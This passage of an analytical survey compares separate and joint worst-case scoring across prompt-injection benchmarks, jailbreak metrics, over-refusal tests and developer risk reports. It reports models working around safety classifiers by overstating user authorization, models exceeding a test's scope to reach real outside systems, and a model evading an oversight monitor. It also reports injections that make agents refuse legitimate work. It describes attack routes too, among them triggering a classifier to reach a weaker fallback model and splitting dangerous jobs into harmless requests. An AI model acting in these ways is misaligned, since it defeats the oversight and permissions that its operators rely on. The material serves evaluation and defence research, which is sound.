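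with a large fixed λ. (They state safety as a quantity that should be high, which reverses the sign of C.) Harm below the limit earns no bonus in this formula. If a policy stays within the limit in every world, the penalty is always zero and the adversary can only look for the lowest performance. If the policy breaks the limit anywhere, a large enough λ makes the adversary look there instead. A single joint score can then rank policies as separate worst cases would.

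As with other penalties, how large λ must be depends on the policies available. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh treat λ as a setting to tune and use 30 in one experiment and 50 in the other.

The experiments involve balancing a pole on a cart and holding a pendulum upright while an adversary disturbs the motion. In the cart task, the paper's method came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 training episodes and kept its cost below the limit of 30. An earlier method with no limit on harm earned slightly less and persistently exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes. In the pendulum task, the earlier method earned more but was unsafe throughout the evaluation. Because the earlier method was not designed to respect a limit, the comparison shows that the constraint works but not whether one adversary is as good as two. The paper describes itself as the first to study safety limits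 with an explicit adversary in the dynamics, although Li and colleagues had trained two such adversaries in 2023.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* has a similar gap, because it also compares a robust method only with a non-robust one. Its method optimizes separate worst cases in a grid world and in a task where a car must climb a hill, and it stays within the limit where the non-robust method can break it.

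No published experiment appears to compare training for separate worst cases with training for joint worst cases under otherwise equal conditions. Such an experiment would use the same learning algorithm and the same U for both, then search for each trained policy's lowest performance and, independently, its highest harm. It would also need tasks with tempting policies, because the two kinds of training could easily produce the same result on machines like Mankowitz and colleagues' walkers, where the same alterations reduce performance and increase harm.

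## Attack tests of language models: capability and safety in the same run or in different ones

Developers of language models also look for the conditions in which their systems do worst. They usually do this by writing hostile inputs, which is called red teaming, rather than by altering a simulator. Each attack the attacker could make is a possible world in these tests, and so is making no attack. Testers typically publish a capability score beside an attack score. The two scores may come from the same runs, from runs with and without an attack, or from unrelated sets of prompts, and what a reader can conclude from them depends on where they came from.

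### Prompt injection and the user's task

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as an email account or a web browser. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while it works for someone else. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, combined 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. After each run, a program inspects the mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. This gives three scores:

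- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Utility under attack and the attack success rate are measured on the same runs. If the agent pays the user's bill and also sends money to the attacker, the run counts only towards attack success. The two rates therefore can't add up to more than 100 per cent. Any remainder is the share of runs in which the attack failed but the agent didn't complete the user's task cleanly either.

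Benign utility is measured in a world without an attack, so reporting it beside the attack success rate does not show how well an agent performs in the worst case, though it may appear to. The following figures for two agents are invented.

| Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops whenever it detects an injection | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Keeps working | 70% | 62% | 3% |

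Someone who saw only benign utility and attack success would choose the agent that stops, even though anyone who can email its user can shut it down. These two metrics together have the same form as the RC objective, which measures performance in the nominal world and harm in the worst one. Using them is reasonable when stopping is safe and attacks are rare, but here the attacker decides how often attacks happen.

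Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence of this kind on GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time. A separate detector scanned everything the tools returned and aborted the agent if it found an injection. Attack success fell from about 48 to 8 per cent. The detector also raised many false alarms, which cut benign utility considerably, so part of the problem was visible in benign utility in this case. A detector with no false alarms would not have changed benign utility, but it would still have stopped the agent whenever it caught an attack. Without added defences, most of the models lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of utility under attack.

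*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists AgentDojo and several other benchmarks that report both attack success and utility. It still criticizes pass-or-fail checks for missing cases where a defence stops the attack but leaves the agent unable to function. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also notes that blanket refusal may lower the attack success rate while leaving the user's legitimate task undone.

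Utility under attack doesn't measure the lowest performance an attacker could cause if the attacks in the test weren't designed to lower performance. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies injected text designed only to make an agent refuse legitimate work. A conventional attack success rate would count such a refusal as a successful defence. The paper found that a caution-first approach backfired most in the models that were initially most robust. It proposes labelling where each warning came from and requiring the agent to verify a warning before refusing.

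An agent can have two different worst attacks, one that makes it stop and one that makes it do harm. A tester who wants separate worst cases for capability and safety has to run both kinds of attack and record each time whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did harm.

### Ignoring hostile text and handling it correctly

Sometimes the user's task requires the agent to process the text that contains the injection. A translator who finds an instruction in a product review should translate it along with the rest. A model that omits the instruction and one that translates it faithfully both resist the attack, so they get the same attack success rate.

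In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built 1,168 examples in which a model's output differs depending on whether it obeys inserted text, ignores it, or treats it as part of the document. In one example, the model has to list the universities in a document into which the testers have inserted a question about another university. The model adds that university to its list if it treats the question as part of the document, leaves it out if it ignores the question, and answers the question if it obeys the inserted text. Security is the share of outputs that don't obey the inserted text, and fidelity is the share that don't ignore it.

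The scores below come from Hermon and colleagues, except for the last column, which follows from the other two. SecAlign is a defence that trains a model to resist injections.

| Model | Security | Fidelity | Neither followed nor ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 44.3–47.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.3–71.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% | 53.8–63.4% |
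| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% | 52.9–67.7% |

None of the 48 configurations did well on both scores. Giving models more time to reason mostly improved security. At the highest setting, security rose by 12.6 points on average, while fidelity fell by 0.9.

The last column is a range because an output can fail in both ways, for example by answering the inserted question and also leaving it out of the list. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the text in 14.8 per cent of outputs and failed to process it as data in 32.3 per cent. If no output did both, 52.9 per cent avoided both failures. If every output that followed the text also failed to process it as data, the figure is 67.7 per cent. Two separately averaged scores therefore don't show how often the failures coincide, even when they come from the same runs. Hermon and colleagues also define a combined rate, the share of outputs that process the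 text as data without following it.

Separate averages are enough if the operator can put a number on the harm from each failure and the total harm is the sum of those numbers. SecAlign reduced the share of outputs in which Llama 3.3 70B followed the text from 52.2 to 0.7 per cent, but raised the share in which it ignored the text from 3.5 to 29 per cent. On these figures, the undefended model is the better choice only if ignoring the text does more than about twice as much harm as following it. That might be true for a court translator whose software can't take actions, but hardly for an agent with access to a bank account. Hermon and colleagues also conclude that the right balance depends on where the model is used.

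Some tasks require the agent to act on what other people have written. *StepGuard* (2026) evaluates its defence on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, software and everyday tasks that includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignored all third-party instructions could fail these tasks even with no attacker present.

### What an attack in a public competition had to achieve

Hermon and colleagues fixed their inserted texts in advance, so their security scores are weak evidence of how the models would fare against an attacker who adapts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini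 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, a judge checked the agent's final reply to the user, and the criteria always included concealment. An attack that made the agent visibly abandon its job would normally have failed. The rates therefore describe harm in worlds where performance looks normal, much like the attacks on simulated robots that raised harm without lowering reward. They don't measure how easily an attacker could stop the agents from working.

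The rates are also averages over all the participants' attempts, good or bad. Successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because the competition's rules gave attackers more information than they would usually have. But an average over attempts isn't an upper bound on what the best attacker could do.

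### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The user is the attacker, and the model's capability adds to the harm because a correct answer to a dangerous question is worse than a wrong one. An evaluator measuring how much help the attacker gets therefore needs to know both how often the model answers and how good the answers are.

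Many early success rates measured only whether the model refused, which can be misleading. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three older open-weight models. When they counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, one family of attacks succeeded in 96.0 per cent of cases. When a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the same family succeeded in 2.7 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of the eight. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses that the researchers reviewed only restated the request.

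Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had already proposed a score that combines both considerations:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the two quality ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal and a useless answer both score 0.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks damage the model's abilities. A low score on a forbidden question doesn't show this, because the model might be either unwilling or unable to answer well. To remove unwillingness as a cause, they gave jailbroken versions of forbidden questions to a model without safety training, and jailbroken versions of harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that best prevented refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most.

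Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with questions that have known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is

(ordinary accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / ordinary accuracy,

where accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model didn't refuse. Some attacks cost almost nothing, while one cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 per cent. Attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused because of its own safety training, two attacks got answers more than 99 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent.

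Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, but more recent evidence suggests that they do. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost on average 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7 per cent. The studies differ in several ways. Nikolić and colleagues compared sizes of Llama 3.1, mostly with attacks from academic papers, while most of the attacks on Claude came from experienced testers. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, which should lower the measured loss. Still, among the models they tested, the more capable ones fairly consistently lost less accuracy. Their transcripts suggest that this is partly because weaker models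 often failed to work out what a disguised question was asking.

The loss remains for some kinds of work. Across all the models, it was 21.8 per cent on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40 per cent.

These averages also give equal weight to attacks that work and attacks that don't. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on harmless biology questions separately from whether the attack could beat the safeguards, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current safeguards. An ineffective attack that ruins the model's answers raises the average tax but has no bearing on danger. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful conversations. On three protected models, they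 compared each attack's loss of accuracy with how often it got past the classifiers on 25 harmful prompts. One automated attack evaded the classifiers 92 to 100 per cent of the time, with a loss of less than 5 per cent on every model. The next best reached 84 per cent on two of the models, with a loss of 10 to 14 per cent.

### Multiplying refusal failures by accuracy

In an invented example, an attack defeats a model's refusals on 80 out of 100 dangerous questions, and the model normally answers 70 per cent of comparable questions correctly. If its accuracy under attack is only 30 per cent, the attacker gets correct answers to 24 per cent of the questions. Using the normal accuracy instead would give 56 per cent, which is too high because it combines refusals measured in a world with the attack and accuracy measured in a world without it.

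The size of the error in the first calculation depends on the model. With the average loss that Zhu and colleagues found for Haiku 4.5, the 56 per cent would fall to about 37. With the loss for Opus 4.6 it would fall to about 52, so the first calculation is nearly right for a strong model. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers' safety arguments shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making models much less capable.

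The 56 per cent isn't a guaranteed upper bound either. Multiplying by overall accuracy assumes the model is as accurate on the questions it answers as on those it refuses. If the 80 questions it answers include all 70 it can get right, and the attack doesn't lower its accuracy, the attacker gets 70 correct answers. A careful evaluator therefore measures accuracy on the questions the model answers, as Nikolić and colleagues do.

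Comparing several attacks brings back the choice between separate and joint worst cases.

| Attack | Refusals defeated | Accuracy of those answers | Correct dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Second | 40% | 65% | 26% |
| Highest figure in each column, multiplied | 80% | 65% | 52% |

The second attack does the most harm, although ranking the attacks by refusals would put it last. The 52 per cent figure is twice what either attack achieves. It would be correct if one attack were worst on both counts, and the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested comes close to that. A developer who sets a limit on correct dangerous answers can use the 52 per cent figure to show that a model stays within the limit under these two attacks, but not that the model exceeds it.

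### Tests of over-refusal

A model that refuses everything passes any jailbreak test. Over-refusal tests detect this by measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests, especially ones that look dangerous. Their prompts are different from those used to test how a model handles harmful requests. *OR-Bench* (2024), for example, generates its toxic prompts as a separate set. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that models typically accepted fewer than 10 per cent of its toxic prompts, and gives over-refusal rates separately.

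Jailbreak tests can reasonably use different prompts to score capability and safety, because a request for help with a phishing email and a question about how to recognize one are separate conversations, and the operator wants the right response to each. The same day could also bring both the harmless requests that the model is most likely to refuse and the jailbreaks that it is least able to resist. If the model handles each conversation independently, that day is a worst-case world for both scores, so separate and joint scores agree. Tests of an agent facing a prompt injection are different, because the user's task and the hostile instruction are in the same run, and how the agent handles one can spoil its handling of the other.

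The independence does not always hold. Suppose a provider tightens its filters for everyone whenever it notices a wave of jailbreaks. Harmless users then get more refusals during an attack than they would in an over-refusal test run when there is no attack. To measure those extra refusals, the tester would need to send the harmless prompts while the filters are tight.

Difficult prompts alone don't make either score a worst case. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* counts a toxic prompt as accepted only if two classifiers agree that the model accepted it. This rule suits the paper's purpose of confirming that the prompts are toxic enough for models to refuse. But it tends to understate danger, because it doesn't count a harmful answer that only one classifier catches.

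### The worst attack and the worst result for each item

Suppose a tester tries two jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests. One works only on the first 50, and the other works only on the last 50. Each has a success rate of 50 per cent, so the worst single attack also has a success rate of 50 per cent. But an attacker who can try both on every request gets all 100 answers.

The tester has to decide whether to average first or to take the maximum first. If s(a,i) is 1 when attack a works on item i and 0 otherwise, then

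max over a of the average over i of s(a,i) ≤ average over i of the max over a of s(a,i).

Both sides are worst cases, but over different uncertainty sets. U contains two worlds on the left, one for each attack, and the right side adds every other way of assigning attacks to requests, much as a rectangular set allows a separate choice in each state.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, makes this argument about attacks that fool image classifiers, using a similar example with two images and two attacks. He shows that the gap can be almost as large as possible. If each of n attacks fools the classifier on a different one of n images, the classifier's error rate is 1/n under the worst single attack and 100 per cent when the attacker chooses the best attack for each image.

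The gap varies widely. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting results for each example but notes that the result for the worst single attack is often very close to the per-example one. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), an image classifier was 48.0 per cent accurate against the worst of three types of attack and 47.0 per cent accurate against all three together. Jailbreaks have produced a wider gap. Souly and colleagues ran 37 of them on three models, and the best single attack scored about 0.74 on each. Choosing the best attack for each prompt raised the scores to between 0.95 and 0.99. In AgentDojo, choosing the best of four injections for each case added about 10 percentage points to the success rate of the strongest one. Part of such a gain may come from the judge, because picking the best of many responses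 can also pick out the judge's mistakes, as Nguyen and colleagues warn.

Whether the higher figure is the right one depends on what attackers can do. Someone who wants a harmful answer can usually read the response and try again. Goodfellow lists cases where this is harder: the service may ban accounts that seem to be probing it, the attacker may not have time to compare options, or the model may respond differently the next time. An attacker with a private copy of the model can avoid a ban by rehearsing on it. Someone who plants an injection on a web page may never learn whether it worked, in which case the rate for a single attack is more realistic.

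Attackers can also raise their chance of success by repeating the same attack. If each try has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − 0.99ᴷ, which is about 60 per cent for 90 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how this can distort comparisons. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a method that chose among 392 responses to each request, and 31 per cent for another that used a single response. If each response had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

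Chouldechova and colleagues also took a model that counted as one of the safest in an earlier comparison and sampled 50 responses to each of 160 supposedly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison had scored 88 per cent, though with a different judge. They point out that such rates measure the share of requests for which an attack eventually works, not the share of attacks that work. The 0.5 per cent rate in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe is successes divided by attempts, so it can't be compared with these rates.

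The choice of attack for each item matters for performance as well as harm. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks. Under attack X, it stops immediately on every task and does no harm. Under attack Y, it finishes all 100 but also does something harmful on 20 of them. If the operator counts each harmful run as a loss of three tasks, the totals are as follows.

| How the attacker chooses | Tasks finished minus 3 × harmful runs |
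|---|---|
| X on every task | 0 |
| Y on every task | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| The more damaging attack for each task | 20 × (1 − 3) + 80 × 0 = −40 |
| Separate worst cases, from X and Y | 0 − 60 = −60 |

An attacker who must use the same attack on every task can lower the total to 0. If the attacker can choose an attack for each task, using Y on the 20 vulnerable tasks and X on the others lowers it to −40. Neither attacker can reach −60, because the agent does harm only in runs where it also finishes the task. Under a fixed limit on harm, the ability to switch attacks makes no difference, because the worst case for performance is still that the agent finishes no tasks, and the worst case for safety is still that it does harm on 20.

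## Testing one system for capability and another for safeguards

Developers of the most capable language models often test different versions of a model for different things. They may measure dangerous abilities on a version that almost never refuses, safeguards on the public product, and usefulness on a third version. Each combination of a model with particular training, safeguards, tools and instructions is a configuration, and each configuration is a separate policy. The argument that separate worst cases give valid guarantees for both safety and performance applies to a single policy, so scores from different configurations need a further argument to connect them.

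### Which combined claims follow

When a model refuses a question, the refusal is no evidence of whether it could have answered. To find out, developers train a "helpful-only" version that complies with nearly every request, or they switch off the classifiers that block harmful conversations. They then try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation, using methods such as longer reasoning, web search or extra training. The result should show what attackers could get if every safeguard failed. To learn how often the safeguards do fail, testers have to attack the product itself. They test usefulness on ordinary work, without attacks.

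Suppose a model with its safeguards off completes a share c of some dangerous tasks, and attackers get past the product's safeguards on a share b of the same tasks. If an attack on the product can succeed only when the safeguards fail and the model can complete the task, the success rate is at most the smaller of b and c. With b at 40 per cent and c at 30 per cent, the rate could be anything from 0 to 30 per cent.

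The bound holds only if the safeguards-off test brought out at least as much ability as a real attacker could. Jailbreaks often make a model less accurate, which leaves some margin. An attacker with better tools or a second model may use up that margin.

No similar bound connects usefulness in one configuration with harm in another, as with the van whose driver could switch off its speed governor. Bounding the product's usefulness from a test with safeguards off also requires knowing the share of ordinary tasks that the safeguards interrupt. If the model completes 90 per cent of ordinary tasks with its safeguards off, and the safeguards interrupt 12 per cent without affecting the rest, the product completes at least 90 − 12 = 78 per cent.

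### An open model trained to be as dangerous as possible

Evaluators can settle a risk question without scoring safeguards if they can show that a model's capability is low enough. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Testing its refusals would have been of limited use because attackers can train them away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the refusals away itself before the release.

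The researchers started from a near-final version of the model and rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security challenges with access to a terminal and a browser. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. They ran the model at its highest reasoning effort.

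On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored above the experts' level of about 20 per cent.

OpenAI then compared the retrained model with o3, an earlier model that it had rated below "High" capability. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. OpenAI used a helpful-only o3 for the biology comparison and the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7 per cent of the time, for the hacking comparison. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It never beat o3 at hacking, and neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that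 even the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

If a well-equipped attacker can't bring the model up to the threshold, the released version is below it too, even if someone removes its refusals. The weak point of this argument is the elicitation. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional hacking challenges. Someone searching open-source code on a private machine might make that many attempts, but needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network. Attackers can also use methods invented after the release, and OpenAI can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

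In some of the comparisons, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models, so the results exaggerate how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers already have. OpenAI's conclusion that it adds little still holds, because correcting this error would make the difference smaller. Weak elicitation is a more serious problem because it makes the model look less dangerous, which favours releasing it.

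### One model, two products

Once a model may have passed a danger threshold, the developer's case for releasing it must also rely on safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests of two products built from the same weights. Fable is open to the public and has classifiers that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the current versions, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

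Some of the main results for version 5.1 come from quite different configurations:

| Question | Configuration | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does it help biologists plan an attack? | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version | Expert users, extended reasoning, web search and research tools | Median rating of 2 out of 4 |
| Can it turn browser bugs into working attacks? | Mythos, safeguards off | 250 trials, on a test version of Firefox without its usual sandbox | 245 working attacks |
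| Can outsiders get working attacks from the public product? | Fable, classifiers on | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests by the firm Trajectory Labs | None from Fable alone |
| Does it respond harmlessly to harmful requests? | The shared model, classifiers off | Single prompts in seven languages | 94.67%, or 99.53% with the instructions used on Anthropic's website |

In biology, Anthropic can't say with confidence whether the model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a known weapon. It assumes the model can, adds classifiers and access controls, and judges the remaining risk to be low but not negligible. In cybersecurity, it puts the model in the lower of two risk tiers but still restricts it, because the model is nearing the higher one. It concludes from the attacks on Fable that jailbreaking the safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible.

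Both judgements combine a capability score from one configuration with safeguard evidence from another. This is a valid way to set a limit on harm if the capability test didn't miss much. The helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, but Anthropic doesn't think this affects its conclusions. Anthropic also suspects this version may be worse than the final model at judging its own plans. If so, an attacker who got past the safeguards would have a slightly better assistant than the experts had.

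Readers can easily attribute a score to the wrong configuration. The card's summary says both Fable and Mythos have the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic has released. But the cyber chapter says that Fable usually passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because the classifiers fired throughout the cyber tests, Anthropic considers Fable's performance on these tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8 and gives no separate capability results for Fable. In the chapter on harmful requests, "Fable 5.1" means the model without its production classifiers. The risk chapter's opening summary says that all the evaluations used the final version of Mythos, but the biology pages describe the earlier helpful-only version.

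The case for low risk can also rely more on safeguards for one model than for another. Anthropic reported that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, was well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained model refused to try. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for Anthropic's higher risk tier. Anthropic calls this result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Until a better test exists, the case for low risk has to depend more on refusals and other safeguards.

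### Why developers test separately

Anthropic considers capability without safeguards the most relevant measure for its risk assessment, and notes that it also describes what users with cyber access to Mythos get. Such a score is conservative if the elicitation is good, because it leaves out any protection from the safeguards.

The capability result also stays valid when the safeguards change. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 blocked more often. Anthropic had to test the new safeguards, but changing what the classifiers allow doesn't alter how well the underlying model writes attacks.

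A safeguard score can become outdated without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Tests of working classifiers couldn't show how safe the product was during that period, but the safeguards-off scores still showed what the models could do for an attacker who found the gap.

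### Interactions between a model and its safeguards

The objection to separate testing is that safeguards can change how well a system does work unrelated to the harms they guard against. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic had run both configurations on the same test, so readers could see the loss.

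When the classifier is triggered, an older model takes over the conversation. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack evaluations ran on this fallback model. If so, an attacker's best route may be to trigger the classifier on purpose and then attack the older model. The handover is a kind of safe stop, and it works only if the older model can resist the attack. Testing Mythos alone can't show whether it does, because that configuration has no fallback.

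Attackers can also bring in other models. In Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs tests, the testers split dangerous jobs into harmless-looking requests and gave them to Fable one at a time. Four of the ten sessions that used this method produced a working attack, each with the help of a weaker second model. In three, the weaker model assembled the attack from material Fable had written. In the fourth, Fable wrote and ran some of the components, and the weaker model wrote the part that aimed them at the target. The method didn't require Fable's classifiers to fail, because Anthropic's policy permits each request on its own.

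Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable. It could check this by giving the second model the same four tasks, human help and time, but no access to Fable. If the second model succeeded about as often, Fable would have added little. If the second model failed, the attacks would show a risk that neither model's separate score reveals.

Safeguards can also prompt new behaviour. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few related problems occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. A test without classifiers can't measure how often a model works around them.

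### When the test itself does harm

A model with its safeguards off can do damage during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a trial of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the cyber safeguards used on public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

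Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. The safeguards were off here too, as is standard for cyber evaluations.

Nine runs in 43 is about 21 per cent, but this isn't an estimate of how often the public product would do the same, because its classifiers might have stopped the work early and few users set it such tasks. A developer still can't dismiss the behaviour as a product of the test, because the public version has the same weights and its classifiers cover only certain subjects. Incidents of this kind in the test configuration led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment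 (models acting against their developers' intentions) in its released models from "very low" to "low".

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for that rating with claims about capability, behaviour and safeguards. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at acting without their overseers noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and similar measures would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment did exist.

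METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that the public version omitted also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

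If a low rating rests mainly on limited capability, it may not last as models improve. A developer can track this by testing a model and a safeguard together, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1 using LinuxArena. In this test, a model tries to complete a hidden task while a second model monitors it, so the success rate depends on both. Against a monitor based on Opus 4.8, Mythos 5.1 escaped detection in 22 per cent of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13.9 per cent with it on. An older model, Mythos Preview, had a rate of 15 per cent in both settings against Anthropic's monitor at the time, which was based on Opus 4.6.

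Anthropic concludes that the new model isn't significantly better at undermining current oversight than its predecessor was at undermining the oversight used at the time. With extended reasoning off, however, its success rate is nearly 50% higher. Measuring only the new model's skill wouldn't have shown how much the better monitor offset it.

In November, with much more access to private data, METR examined a different part of the risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up research. After such a review, a developer that had argued only that its models were below a threshold would need a different argument, even if the risk really was low. OpenAI's case for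 releasing gpt-oss depends heavily on the model being below a threshold, so the quality of the elicitation matters a great deal there.

### Elicitation and scenarios in the EU Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted under Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), gives developers a way to decide which configuration to test. Following the chapter is a voluntary way for developers of advanced AI models to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. It asks them to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which should at least match what realistic attackers could achieve and the tools users are expected to have. Testing a helpful-only model without a browser could fall short if attackers would have one.

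ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the code also requires companies that sign it to list the large-scale risks their model could create and write risk scenarios describing how each might happen in the real world. Four kinds of risk need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A well-written scenario specifies who has access to what, which determines the configuration to test. The following examples are invented and use products like Fable and Mythos.

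| Scenario | Configuration to test | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights | The model without classifiers, retrained to comply | Dangerous capability, with strong elicitation |
| A stranger jailbreaks the public product | The product with its classifiers and fallback model | Harm under attack, including attacks that use other models |
| An employee of a vetted company misuses its access | The restricted product with its looser safeguards | Harm under attack, using the permissions the company has |
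| A hospital uses the public product while attackers probe it | The product with its filters as tight as they become during attacks | Completed work and harm in the same runs |

A developer with a fixed limit on harm can check these scenarios one at a time. To weigh benefits against harm, though, the developer needs both scores from the product the hospital uses, because a usefulness score from the restricted product would count work that the filters might block for the hospital.
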